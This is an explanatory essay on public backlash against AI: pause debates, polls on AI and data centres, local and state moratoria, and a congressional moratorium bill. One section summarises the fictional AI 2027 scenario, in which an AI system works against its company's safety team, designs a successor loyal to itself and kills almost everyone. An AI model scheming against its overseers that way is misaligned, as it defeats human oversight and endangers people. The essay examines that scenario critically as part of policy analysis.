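| AI is important, but much like other technologies | General worries, and a mild form of the existential-risk route | Some restraint, perhaps too little |
| Superintelligence would bring decisive power, and a rival may get it first | National security | A race, unless officials decide that racing is itself a threat |
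| Superintelligence threatens everyone, including the country that builds it | Existential risk and national security | The strongest restraint |

Futerman calls the middle row the "valley of doom". A government in that row understands AI well enough to want it badly but does not fear it enough to hold back. In Carlsmith's race game, it would be a player that values winning highly, thinks disaster unlikely, and so rushes whatever its rival does. Campaigners could therefore make matters worse if they persuade officials that superintelligence is possible but not that it is dangerous.

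The historical support is suggestive. The Baruch Plan, a 1946 US proposal for international control of atomic energy, failed although both sides knew how destructive the weapons were. Futerman also cites work by Nathan Sears, who found across several cases that fear of a foreign enemy tends to outweigh fear of a shared danger. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is a counterexample. A few cases cannot show how deep the valley is, or whether a government has to pass through it. Futerman admits that "awake" conflates taking superintelligence seriously with a view of who or what the enemy is. A president could become frightened of AI itself without first wanting to win a race.

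The distinction matters most after a warning shot. If hackers used an AI system to shut down a power grid, people would argue for days or weeks about what went wrong. If they concluded that companies are building systems nobody can control, the obvious response would be to slow down. If they concluded that terrorists or China had attacked the country with AI, the obvious response would be to quickly give the country's defenders better AI. Companies and officials who already wanted to go faster would promote the second explanation. Futerman therefore urged safety advocates to prepare the public before any such incident.

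Something similar happened in 2026 without a disaster. In ChinaTalk's *How AI Becomes a Political Crisis*, Jordan Schneider, interviewing Leicht, described how an administration publicly committed to leaving AI alone intervened abruptly after learning what Mythos, an Anthropic model, could do in cyberattacks. Leicht explained that banks had taken their fears to the Treasury, and the issue spread from there. Officials settled on giving defenders early access to new models so they can repair their software before everyone else can use those models. This approach suits hacking, but Leicht noted that early access would do little against engineered diseases, because nobody can make and store enough vaccines in advance. This arrangement may delay a model's release, but it does not slow the training of the next one, which is roughly what Futerman's argument predicts when officials see the danger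 as people misusing AI.

### A brake that grows with speed

Leicht was earlier more hopeful about backlash, at least as a limit on how fast AI can advance. In the April 2025 essay *Homeostatic AI Progress*, Leicht compared AI development to a body that regulates its own temperature. The faster AI progresses, the more resistance it creates, which slows it down again.

Some of that resistance comes from within the industry. A company that has to serve many new customers hires lawyers, marketers and managers, and may lose the culture that made its research good. It also runs short of chips, because the supply each year is largely fixed and a chip that serves customers is unavailable for research. Leicht noted that if an AI agent can work for twice as long and people use it twice as often, it needs four times as much computing power.

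Public backlash adds to these pressures. Leicht agrees with Sterri and Skjelbred that speed matters, and points to two earlier waves of automation. Skilled weavers rose up violently when machines suddenly took over their work, but machines took over farming slowly enough for people to move to cities and find other jobs. A very fast AI takeoff would look more like weaving, and Leicht expected politicians to respond with crackdowns.

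The essay lists several ways the brake could fail. AI might speed up AI research directly. Leicht was sceptical of this but conceded that readers who expected it would find the argument unpersuasive, and by 2026 the possibility had become much harder to dismiss. AI might also relieve the chip shortage or help governments manage the transition. Companies could also stop releasing their best systems and use them only for research, but Leicht thought investors would want to see results in the real economy before funding ever larger projects, and so would not allow it.

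In the ChinaTalk interview the following year, Leicht took the last possibility more seriously. If unemployment reached 10%, people would be angry that AI was everywhere, and governments would stop companies from selling it to employers. A developer could still move its chips to internal research and keep building better models.

The shortage of chips then has the opposite effect. Suppose a developer uses half its chips to serve customers and half for research, and a new law removes half its customers. This frees a quarter of its chips. If they all go to research, research gets 50% more computing power. But the developer also loses revenue, so it may be unable to buy the next generation of chips. Backlash against AI products could therefore speed up frontier development for a year or so and slow it later. If takeoff lasts 18 months, the initial speedup might be the only effect that matters.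 Leicht thought the most likely result of a halt to AI at work was a collapse in investment, in which case the slowdown would come sooner.

Self-regulation can also fail through delay. A thermostat that responds an hour late lets a room overheat and then makes it too cold. Leicht made a similar point when discussing Mythos with ChinaTalk, saying that a government that ignores a growing problem for long enough will overreact the first time it has to notice. If the public reacts strongly but late, AI could progress unchecked for a year and then halt suddenly, which is the chaotic outcome that the comparison with body temperature seems to rule out.

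### Why Leicht opposes a mass movement

Although Leicht expects a backlash, he does not want AI safety advocates to organise one. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, published in September 2025, he argued that mass movements need fixed demands and visible victories, and that AI safety has neither. The right policy changes with the technology. If a movement had formed in 2023 to halt AI at the level of GPT-4, its demand would have been unworkable two years later. Nobody can observe a fall in the risk of extinction, whereas road safety campaigners can count deaths and move from seat belts to speed limits without losing their supporters.

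Leicht expected such a movement to drift towards more popular causes, like jobs, the environment or hostility to large technology companies. Organising could also weaken existing support. In 2025, 99 senators voted to remove a proposed federal ban on state AI laws from a bill, and Leicht thought they did so because the opposition looked spontaneous. If wealthy safety donors had visibly built that opposition, the ban's supporters could have dismissed it as manufactured. Leicht preferred small groups with a specific interest, such as young people, artists or trade unions.

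*Seductive Salience* extends the argument to anyone who hopes that AI will become a major election issue. Salience is how much an issue affects how people vote or act. Once AI's salience is high, Leicht argued, policy depends less on what AI is doing than on the general political mood. Voters will blame AI for unemployment that has other causes, and politicians will tie AI to whatever they were already fighting about. A broad coalition can still block a bill, because its members only need to agree that they dislike it, but they would have to agree on much more to write a good law.

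Leicht concludes that advocates and companies should settle the most delicate questions, including frontier safety and international treaties, before the public is paying close attention. He acknowledges that this delays the public's say, but argues that it is acceptable for elected officials to work out a policy first and let voters judge the result. This defence is weaker if the policy concerns a point of no return, because voters could not reverse the result. It also assumes that companies will compromise without public pressure. Leicht partly grants this when he warns the industry that refusing every rule will give its opponents good reason to stir up the public.

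Others think safety advocates cannot succeed without a broader base. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes that case, and *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* suggests building a coalition around worries about the concentration of power, which people with little else in common share. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* found that striking Hollywood writers, residents fighting a data centre and researchers who study the singularity still had little to connect them.

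### The argument over a pause

In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced a bill to halt data centre construction. Leicht responded with *Press Play To Continue* (2026), which argues that even people who care only about catastrophic risk should oppose a pause.

Leicht considers the present situation fortunate because progress depends on huge data centres that governments can see, several private companies compete at the frontier, and democracies control most of the supply chain. A pause could break this arrangement, and whatever replaced it might be harder to govern. Leicht therefore thinks a pause makes sense only under an enforceable international treaty, since a single country that refused to join could become the new centre of AI development.

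Leicht then argues that if American politics produced a pause, the United States would be pausing alone, which he considers worse than not pausing at all. The idea appeals to the left wing of one party and the populist wing of the other, but a bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate. If a crisis supplied those votes, most of the coalition would care about jobs, inequality or the environment. A treaty would take years, and the presidential primaries would be approaching, so politicians would pass the domestic pause, claim a victory and leave the treaty for later.

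*Contra Leicht on AI Pauses* replies that a pause is meant to buy time and that a lucky starting position is of little use if the race ends in extinction. It argues that American security officials would never accept a halt that bound only their own country, so the president would either veto it or negotiate a wider one. It also finds Leicht's fear oddly specific, because safety advocates would need enough influence to make a pause happen but too little to shape it. It adds that an anti-AI movement is forming anyway, so safety advocates may as well try to steer it.

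In an online reply, Leicht said the prediction about security officials was just as specific, since it required them to be strong enough to delay a popular law through months or years of negotiation, yet unable or unwilling to kill it. Leicht agreed that the movement would form with or without safety advocates, but worried that they would damage their reputation by joining it while changing little about its demands.

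The bill would ban exports of advanced AI chips to countries without comparable protections, so its sponsors did consider the problem of development moving abroad. Leicht objects that export bans don't affect chips already in other countries, and that the supply chain could move over time. His prediction is also about what the sponsors would later give up to win a majority, which the bill's first draft doesn't show.

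The reply identifies a gap in his own plan, which begins with transparency rules and whistleblower protection, moves on to independent audits, and then adds narrow measures to fix whatever the auditors find. If they find that a system is too dangerous to build, the plan does not specify who would stop it. Leicht later told ChinaTalk that a modest, coordinated slowdown could work if companies moved some computing power from training new models to running existing ones. But he thought the United States would need large concessions from China in return, because a pause limited to frontier AI would restrain work where America leads, while China used the time to improve its chipmaking. Chinese industrial policy would be very hard to verify.

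### Public pressure in *AI 2027*

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, narrates a takeoff month by month through a fictional American company, OpenBrain, and its Chinese rival, DeepCent. Public anger appears early but achieves little. In late 2026, after AI has disrupted the job market for junior programmers, 10,000 people protest in Washington. A few months later, OpenBrain decides not to release a new model that triples the pace of its algorithmic progress. Apart from Chinese spies, only about 200 of the company's researchers and 50 government officials know what the model can do.

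AI 2027 forecasts that Congress and the courts will be too slow, too divided and too poorly informed to intervene. The president considers nationalising OpenBrain, but advisers from the technology industry talk him out of it. Then China steals the model. The White House tightens security and orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, and OpenBrain keeps accelerating. The theft is the kind of warning shot Futerman later described, except that the culprit is foreign.

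In the scenario, the public gets a chance to influence AI policy in October 2027. OpenBrain's newest system does AI research better than any human, and the company's safety team has evidence that the system is working against them. After someone leaks the team's memo to the *New York Times*, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. One American in five now calls AI the country's most important problem. The White House responds by creating an Oversight Committee of officials and company leaders, which has to decide whether to stop using the system while DeepCent is about two months behind.

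The story then splits into two endings. In the first, the committee votes 6 to 4 to carry on with some quick fixes. The system designs a successor that is loyal to itself, and in 2030 AI kills almost everyone. In the second, the committee votes 6 to 4 to slow down. The company returns to an older model, brings in outside researchers and trains new systems whose reasoning people can read. The president also forces rival American companies to hand most of their chips to OpenBrain to keep the country's lead. Superintelligence still arrives in 2028, only months later than in the first ending, and a small committee controls it. China does not slow down in either ending.

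Public pressure in this story helps create the committee but cannot decide the vote. It also comes at least nine months after AI has begun to multiply the speed of research, because the company hides what it has. Leicht thought the scenario underestimated politicians. In *Homeostatic AI Progress*, he argued that a president elected on promises about jobs would crack down once AI began to replace office workers, and that a state government or a 2028 candidate would take up the cause if the president did not. Vice President JD Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, was less confident. When asked in a 2025 interview whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, he said he did not know, because China might not pause too.

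A scenario like this can show that a series of events is consistent, and it can expose a step that a shorter argument would skip. Here that step is the leak, without which the public would not know there was a decision to influence. But the authors chose when the leak happened and how each member voted, so the story provides no evidence about how often such leaks occur or whether protest changes votes. Detail can also make a story feel more probable, even though each added event makes the whole sequence less probable. The authors said their uncertainty rose sharply for anything after 2026.

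Some of the scenario's early predictions have held up. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), written by one of the scenario's co-authors, credits it with foreseeing the rapid spread of AI coding agents in early 2026. This is a reason to take the group's technical forecasts seriously, but it is much weaker evidence for the scenario's later account of committees and voters.

### Simulation games and the plan for 2040

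Simulation games let people other than the author make the decisions. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises while preparing *AI 2027*. In Intelligence Rising, a separate series, players act as the leaders of governments and AI companies. Its facilitators reported in 2024 that, across 43 games held over four years, races tended to destabilise the game. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them last, and sudden crises could change the course of events.

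The facilitators did not describe public pressure as one of the main patterns. This is only weak evidence that public pressure matters little, because a player acting as president does not face an election, and the organisers largely determine how the imaginary public behaves. The games are better evidence about how people bargain when they believe a rival is close behind. In this respect they support Leicht's doubts about treaties, though the players knew that no real lives depended on their choices.

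The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, puts superintelligence in 2030 if nobody intervenes, about two years later than the project's earlier scenario did. Unlike that scenario, it is a recommendation, and describes how the United States and China could agree to delay superintelligence for another decade. Rodriguez and Cox, introducing an interview with the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, noted that the world economy would still roughly double every year during this slowdown. Voters who wanted life to stop changing so quickly might not see that as a slowdown.

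In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan assumes the political change it most needs to explain. Its authors individually give it a 3% to 15% chance of happening, and estimate a 48% chance that the agreement would collapse or be seriously damaged within ten years. If the first figures refer only to reaching the agreement, the chance that governments sign it and it lasts a decade without serious damage is between about 2% and 8%. The plan may still be the best one available, as its authors believe, but it is not a forecast of what public concern will produce.

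In *AI 2040*, voters exert pressure through the 2028 presidential campaign, in which both candidates try out increasingly dramatic ideas about AI. One reader asked why these would lead to a complicated treaty with China, which most politicians regard as a separate subject. The simplest proposal has an advantage when candidates compete to sound tough on unpopular companies, and the reader thought that proposal would be a government takeover. American law already gives the president wide powers over industry for national defence. A takeover could satisfy much of the public's anger at technology executives while the research continued under a government with its own reasons to stay ahead of China.

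## What polls and survey experiments show about public resistance

Miller, Leicht and the others make assumptions about what the public wants and how strongly it feels, and surveys can test some of them. Polls measure how many people agree with a position better than how much the issue matters to them (its salience), because someone may favour an AI law whenever a pollster asks but never think about it otherwise. American polls in 2026 found wide support for AI rules and strong opposition to nearby data centres, but few voters ranked either issue above the economy.

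### Support for slower AI

In a 2025 Gallup poll, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if AI capabilities developed more slowly as a result. But most people would not notice if next year's models arrived six months late, so respondents would be giving up very little.

British opinion looks similar. Polls have found that 89% of people want an independent AI regulator with real enforcement powers, and only 15% think there is enough regulation now. This support does not show whether people want a regulator that could approve or refuse dangerous steps in AI development, as Carlsmith suggests, or one that would spend its time on deepfakes and chatbots.

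Fewer people support banning AI than regulating it. Dreksler, Caviola and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective Experience in AI Systems*, asked American adults in May 2024 about AI systems that could have experiences such as pleasure and pain. Of the public, 66% wanted governments to regulate such systems immediately, but only 31% wanted a ban and 41% opposed one. Among AI researchers, 66% opposed a ban. The survey is old and concerns conscious AI, not highly capable AI, but it suggests that large majorities for "regulation" do not imply majorities for a halt.

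One popular demand, that AI not be trained on copyrighted work without consent, would reduce the data that frontier developers need. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) found that 90% of 212 members of the public opposed training without consent, as did 64% of the AI practitioners they surveyed. Most respondents were European, and many came through Reddit, university mailing lists and a survey-exchange site, so the figures are not representative of any country's population. Supporters of a consent rule probably care more about artists and writers than about the speed of AI.

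### Opposition to data centres

Opinion on data centres has changed unusually fast. According to Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* (2026), 65% of American voters supported building them across the country in March 2025, and 14% opposed it. By April 2026, about 36% supported it and 53% opposed it.

The *National Pre-election Study* (2026) found similar results among 3,915 likely voters surveyed between 27 and 30 October. It asked whether building new data centres was "good or bad for the country". The question described data centres as large facilities full of computer servers and did not mention AI. Some 52% answered bad, including 32% who chose "very bad", and 26% answered good.

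Change Research also tested whether mentioning AI changes opposition to data centres. One version of its April question explained that data centres power technologies such as AI, and the other said only that they store and process information. Opposition was 55% in the first version and 51% in the second. The small difference suggests that fear of AI is not the main reason people oppose data centres, although by then many people may already have associated data centres with AI, which would hide the effect.

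Polls about people's own communities vary more. In a June 2026 Reuters/Ipsos survey of 4,531 people, reported in Traders Union's *U.S. voters show resistance to AI data center expansion, Reuters/Ipsos poll finds*, 57% said they would oppose a data centre in their community. Gallup's figure, published in May, was 71%. Pluribus News noted that this was higher than peak opposition to building nuclear power plants, which was 63% in 2001. Because the two polls were so close together, the 14-point gap is probably due more to wording and answer choices than to a change in opinion. Trends within a single poll are therefore more reliable than comparisons between polls.

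### How the exit polls fit together

*How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026), published by Time the day after the elections, reported that opposition to data centres had helped to shape key races. *Is AI on defense after the midterms?* (Mathis, 2026) cited Time's figure that 56% of voters had called AI data centres a "major" factor in their vote for Congress. But *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, reported that data centre regulation was not among the top issues for most voters.

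Both can be true because they answer different questions. People asked how much each issue affected their vote can call all of them major, while people asked for the single most important issue can name only one. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) describes the exit-poll majority as people who called data centres either a crucial or a major factor. The 56% therefore probably combines those two answers, and would include someone who considered living costs crucial and data centres only major.

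Data centres did far worse on the other type of question. Reason cites an October NBC News poll in which 3% of voters named AI data centres as the country's most important issue. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that in the Associated Press' election poll, about four in ten voters chose the economy and three in ten the state of democracy. Roughly half of voters in that poll called the cost of living crucial to their vote, according to EconoTimes' *Four in 10 Voters Said Their Congressional Vote Was Meant to Oppose* (2026).

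| Type of question | AI data centres | Economy or cost of living |
|---|---|---|
| How much did this issue affect your vote? | 56% major, probably including crucial | About 50% crucial |
| What is the most important issue? | 3% | About 40% |

The Associated Press and ABC News appear to have shared a survey, so different samples probably don't explain the disagreement. The Associated Press poll covered about 80,000 voters, and ABC News' *Voter Polls for 2026 US House Election* (2026) lists up to 79,668 respondents. Mathis and Reason both paraphrase the data centre question, and its exact wording could move the 56% by several points but could hardly close the gap with 3%.

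Voters gave similar priorities in other polls. In October, Hartig's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), written for the Pew Research Center, reported that voters ranked the economy first. In July, Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026) found that democracy, the economy, immigration and healthcare made up 84% of voters' top choices, leaving 16% for every other issue, even as opposition to data centres grew.

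The 3% may still understate how much the subject matters to voters. Reason argues that anger about data centres feeds wider anger about prices, because voters' main concern is that the centres will raise electricity bills. Someone who named the cost of living as the top issue could have been thinking of data centres. But a politician could satisfy that voter by making technology companies pay for their own power, which would not necessarily slow AI research.

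Voters may also call an issue a major factor without changing their vote because of it. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most voters who opposed a local data centre backed Democrats. Most Republicans opposed one too, but they still predominantly voted Republican. Democrats who featured data centres in their advertising tended to do worse than those who did not, according to Reason, which suggests that the issue no longer set Democrats apart because candidates of both parties had turned against data centres. Alternatively, Democrats in difficult races may have been more likely to try the subject.

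Democrats had a 21-point advantage on data centres among voters in battleground races in a poll for Climate Power, an environmental advocacy group, according to NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center* (2026). However, voters can prefer one party's position on an issue and still choose a candidate for other reasons.

### Which harms make people act

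Social Change Lab, a nonprofit that studies protest movements, tried to measure what turns concern about AI into action. For a randomised trial in March 2026, it registered its plan before collecting data. It asked 3,467 British adults to read about different AI harms and then measured their willingness to act.

Environmental harms scored highest, at 100. Job losses scored 58, damage to human relationships 38, and human extinction 14, the lowest. Because the top score is exactly 100, the index probably measures each harm relative to the highest-scoring one. If so, extinction moved people about a seventh as much as environmental harms did, and its score does not mean that 14% of readers were ready to act.

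By the end of the study, more than a quarter of participants had signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is stronger evidence than a promise to act, though signing a petition during a survey takes little effort. The result is also somewhat encouraging for people who want a broad coalition, because the petition asked for AI regulation in general, so people worried about water supplies and people worried about superintelligence could both sign it. These groups may later disagree about what the regulation should contain.

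The Seismic Foundation surveyed more than 10,000 people in five countries and found that their leading worry was AI replacing human relationships, ahead of job losses. But people's biggest worry is not always what moves them. In the British trial, concerns about relationships moved people less than concerns about jobs, and both moved them far less than concerns about the environment. This adds to the doubts about Sterri and Skjelbred's strategy, which relies on job losses to mobilise people, although losing a job may provoke people more than reading about job losses.

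The environmental result fits American trends. Ramakrishnan and Sanders (2026) reported in *One issue where Republicans and Democrats are unified before the midterms* that 53% of Americans were extremely or very concerned about AI's environmental effects, up from 41% a year earlier. Global Strategy Group's *Voters hesitant on data centers in their community generally* (2026), a memo also written for Climate Power, found voters receptive to local data centres that run on wind and solar power. Climate Power wants more clean energy, so it had a reason to look for that answer. But of the harms in the trial, environmental damage perhaps has the weakest connection to takeoff, because a company could meet the objection by switching to solar power and still train the same models.

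Extinction is much closer to what worries safety researchers, and the public seems to be losing interest in related dangers. According to the Seismic Foundation, concern about losing control of AI fell from 67% to 36% in two years. If the two figures come from comparable questions, public fear fell while AI systems were becoming far more capable. Participation in protests is also low. PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction risk, drew about 300 people to its largest protest, in London in February 2026, while a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town collected more than 1,800 signatures. The comparison exaggerates the difference because marching takes more effort than signing a petition, but the petition drew on a far smaller population.

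Warnings about extinction may persuade politicians even if they are a poor basis for a mass movement. ControlAI, a British campaign group with a team of three, used them to win public support for AI safety measures from more than 100 members of Parliament. In experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, the political scientists Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found that stories about existential risk increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate harms. These results fit Leicht's preference for settling frontier safety through small groups and officials better than Miller's hope of a public revolt.

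### Differences between the parties

Republicans and Democrats both dislike data centres, but Democrats dislike them more. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, about two-thirds of Democrats and half of Republicans would oppose one in their community. The gap was wider in a July survey by Politico and the polling firm Public First about a data centre within three miles of home. According to the Washington Examiner's *Democrats lead opposition to data centers* (2026), 53% of 2024 Kamala Harris voters were opposed, compared with 33% of Trump voters. Hostility had also grown faster among Democrats. Ramakrishnan and Sanders found that Democrats accounted for much of the rise in environmental concern.

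Members of Congress are similarly divided. Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) scored them from 1 (most sceptical of AI) to 5 (most enthusiastic). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the party averages were close on AI safety, jobs, regulation and national security.

Agreement between the parties on AI safety is useful for anyone who wants a law on frontier AI development, since it would probably need votes from both. The agreement may be fragile, though. Parties have less reason to take opposing positions on a subject few voters care about. If AI safety became as prominent as data centres, Democrats and Republicans could divide over it as well. Campaigners who gained public attention might then lose the votes they need to pass a law.

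### How firm the opposition is

Opposition to data centres persists even when a poll question mentions some economic benefits. In early June 2026, the news service Center Square asked 2,585 registered voters whether local governments should be cautious about approving data centres or encourage them for the sake of jobs, tax revenue and America's digital economy. According to The Answer San Diego's *Poll* (2026), 62% chose caution and 24% encouragement. But caution is a mild option, and people who choose it may still accept a project after a public hearing and some concessions.

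Other polls suggest that many opponents would bargain. E&E News' *What do people know about data centers?* describes a Politico survey of more than 2,000 people in which many were willing to support a local data centre even if it slightly raised their electricity bills. Many also admitted knowing little about data centres, and their views shifted noticeably with new information. Global Strategy Group called voters' opinions "deeply fluid". A better offer to the local community may therefore be the most likely way to reduce the opposition, and it would not affect frontier development.

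None of these questions included the argument that matters most in a race, that China will build superintelligence first if the United States slows down. The Gallup question set safety against speed but left out rivals. A stronger test would randomly give one group the warning about China, a second group the warning along with a plan for a verified agreement, and a third group neither. If support for slowing AI fell in the first group but not in the second, voters would be willing to slow down only if China did too, like the countries in Carlsmith's game.

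Surveys are an even worse guide to what people will accept once AI brings them large benefits. In 2026, a respondent who favours slower AI is giving up benefits that are still abstract. If AI systems were producing new cancer treatments, pausing would delay treatment for people the respondent knows, and support for a pause could fall quickly. Sudden job losses could push opinion the other way, and which came first might matter more than anything people now tell pollsters. Support for building data centres fell 29 points in 13 months and could recover just as fast.

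## What opposition to data centres has stopped

During 2026, opponents blocked or delayed scores of American data centre projects, but the industry still built more than ever. Frontier AI development needs many chips, but they can be almost anywhere. A cancelled project therefore slows AI only if the company can't put the chips elsewhere.

### Cancelled and delayed projects

News organisations often take their figures from Data Center Watch, which counts the projects that local opposition has blocked or delayed. Its latest tally covers April to June 2026 and lists 45 projects worth $68 billion, according to TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026). Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* counted at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion in the previous three months, roughly as much as in all of 2025. The organisation also found 843 groups fighting data centres, in every state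 except Hawaii, so the lower number does not show that opposition was fading.

The public summary for the first quarter does not define "blocked" or "delayed", although the difference matters. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed*, a summary of its first two-year count, classed $18 billion of projects as blocked and $46 billion as delayed. If the latest total splits in the same proportions, opponents blocked about $19 billion of projects and delayed the rest for an unknown time.

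Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, an AI security consultancy, and sells the reports that contain its full list of projects, which makes its counts hard for outsiders to check. Companies have more reason to buy a report on political risk if the risk looks serious, though this doesn't mean the counts are wrong.

A newer count, from the tracker Relae, includes only cancellations. *Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026), published by the planning news site Planetizen, reports that community opposition ended 16 projects from July to September, compared with seven a year earlier. Local governments formally refused seven of the 16 and stopped four through zoning bans, and developers withdrew the other five. The projects were worth $64 billion in total, an average of $4 billion each, compared with an average of $1.5 billion in Data Center Watch's latest tally. Opponents may have begun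 to defeat larger projects, or the two trackers may value projects differently.

Some of these were important victories. In July, Quality Technology Services gave up a plan for a 2,100-acre data centre near a Civil War battlefield in Virginia after protests and legal challenges, S&P Global reported. But the dollar values are for planned investment, and companies can still spend most of that money elsewhere.

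Total construction has kept growing. Data Center Frontier's *CBRE* reports that 7.5 gigawatts (GW) of capacity was under construction in North America's main markets in the first half of 2026, a record and about 25% more than a year earlier. Tenants had already leased 80% of it. Some higher estimates of disruption have little to do with protest. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) traces the claim in its title to a Bloomberg article about the industry's dependence on Chinese electrical parts.

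### State and local moratoria

In July 2026, New York became the first US state to impose a moratorium on large data centres. Governor Kathy Hochul's order applies to new projects that need more than 50 megawatts of power, according to Data Center Watch's *New York's Moratorium Marks a New Phase in Data Center Politics* (2026). The order lasts for up to a year while officials study the effects on the electricity grid, water and air. Data centres and other large projects seeking more than 12 gigawatts in total were waiting to connect to the state's grid.

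Texas followed in August, when its Republican governor, Greg Abbott, halted new grid connections until the state completed an audit. He extended the pause to state permits in September. Bills for statewide bans or delays were less successful. By July, lawmakers in 14 states other than New York had considered them, and six of the bills had failed. Maine's legislature passed a ban lasting until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it because it did not exempt a project already under development, according to the Washington Examiner's *Here are the states and cities pushing back against data centers*.

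Local moratoria are far more common. *Coming to a county near you* (Aton, 2026) reported that by August, most states had at least one city or county that had moved to pause construction. In Georgia, almost 40 local governments had approved some form of moratorium. Many of these pauses are short or exempt existing projects. Charlotte, North Carolina, adopted a 150-day pause in June that exempts existing projects, according to Route Fifty's *Many localities have tried data center moratoriums, tracker finds* (2026). Others last longer, such as the one in Edmond, Oklahoma, which the city extended after the November elections until 30 June 2027.

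An October audit by the research firm SemiAnalysis examined individual data centre projects in areas with local moratoria to estimate how much the moratoria would delay them (Tom's Hardware, *300-plus local data center bans have only delayed just three US projects*). These areas had about 21 GW of projects, but the moratoria were likely to delay only three, totalling about 2.3 GW. Most moratoria did not cover the project's site, the permit it needed or the time when it needed approval. For example, a county can announce a pause after a developer has its permits, or end one before the developer needs its next approval.

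SemiAnalysis expects 38 GW of data centres to come online in 2027, or 2.3 GW about every three weeks. The location of the moratoria may also limit their effect. *Most Data Center Bans Are in Metro Areas* (Tilton, 2026) found that most bans were in metropolitan areas, while new building was moving to rural ones.

The audit probably understates the delay as of December, because it excluded the pause on state permits in Texas and came before voters elected several governors who had promised moratoria. *Datacenter Industry Model* states that SemiAnalysis sells its forecasts to cloud companies, chip suppliers and investors. This gives SemiAnalysis a commercial interest, since some of those customers would prefer to hear that construction is on schedule, although investors would lose money if a forecast were too optimistic.

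### Promises made in the midterms

Campaigns in the 2026 midterms spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centres, according to ABC News, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one. More than half of voters in exit polling called data centres a major factor in their vote. The issue changed what the winners had promised to do, although Heatmap's *Was This Really the Data Center Election?* (2026) argued that it probably did not flip many votes.

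Data Center Watch's *Support for Data Center Regulation Gains Ground in 2026 Midterm Elections* (2026) examined the public positions of 34 winning governors. Some form of tighter rules had the support of 32, including 12 who backed bans or moratoria. The other 20 supported regulation or allowing construction under conditions that a company could often meet by paying more. Two days after the election, OpenAI published new commitments to the communities where it builds and asked lawmakers for clear rules.

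Voters were also hostile when they decided on data centres directly. *More cities move to ban data centers after midterm backlash* (Greenwood, 2026) cites a count by the election website Ballotpedia of 47 local measures that voters had decided in 2026 by 4 November. Voters chose tighter control in 46 of them.

The new governors could do much more than the local moratoria have. Thomas (2026) found in *Newly Elected Governors Could Pause 41% of America's Planned Data Centers* that nine states have a governor or governor-elect who has promised or already imposed a pause. Those states contain 158.6 GW of planned capacity. Thomas's company, Cleanview, sells the project data behind this estimate.

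More than half of that capacity, 88.4 GW, is in Texas. Its governor-elect, Gina Hinojosa, suggested halting all new data centres and approvals until the state passes laws to protect residents. Republicans still control the state Senate by 19 seats to 12, so Hinojosa will need a deal with them to pass those laws. Most of the candidates who promised a moratorium said it would end once new rules were ready.

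The 41% figure is also a share of a very large pool of plans. If 158.6 GW is 41% of the pool, the total is about 387 GW, or roughly ten years of construction at the pace SemiAnalysis expects for 2027. Developers could not build all of this soon even if nobody objected, and when they lose one site, they often have others.

Pauses on new projects also take time to affect the supply of computing power. Thomas counts 56.7 GW of data centres already under construction nationwide, which the promised pauses are less likely to affect. That is enough for about 18 months at the expected pace of 38 GW a year. If every state stopped approving new projects at the start of 2027, data centres could keep opening at that pace until about the middle of 2028. The AI Futures Project expects a full-speed takeoff to last about 18 months too.

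Governors may be able to restrict supply faster through electricity. Many developers plan to build their own gas plants because connecting to the grid would take years. These plants need air permits, often issued by offices that a governor controls. SemiAnalysis expects equipment on or near the site to power well over half of new American data centres from 2028. A state that refused air permits could leave a company with a finished building and too little power to run it.

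### The bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act, which Sanders and Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March, would apply nationwide. According to *Pausing isn't policy*, an Asterisk essay by Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge, the bill covers any site used to develop AI models at scale, and any site with more than 20 megawatts of power that can deliver at least 20 kilowatts to each rack of servers. Ordinary cloud and business data centres can also meet the second definition, so the bill would restrict some buildings that have little to do with AI.

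The halt would continue until Congress had passed laws that:

- require the government to review AI products before release
- prevent AI from displacing workers
- protect households from higher electricity bills
- let communities veto data centres
- ban subsidies for data centres
- require union labour

Only the first condition directly concerns the most capable models, and it applies only when a company releases a product. A developer could still train a dangerous model and use it privately for research. None of the conditions requires progress in alignment research. If Congress passed all six laws with a weak review process, the halt would end even if AI had become no safer. The halt would continue if Congress passed a strict review process but could not agree on union labour.

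In Carlsmith's calculation, delay is worthwhile only while it reduces the risk of disaster quickly enough. The bill would instead make the length of the delay depend on negotiations about energy and employment. The delay could still help if researchers used the time well, but the bill would not give them more computing power or require companies to move staff to safety work.

The bill had few prominent supporters at first but gained some during the year. In June, Frank Pallone, the top Democrat on the House committee responsible for energy, called for a national moratorium. A week later, *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* (Siegel and Portuondo, 2026) reported that the committee was about to vote on data centre legislation that did not include a moratorium.

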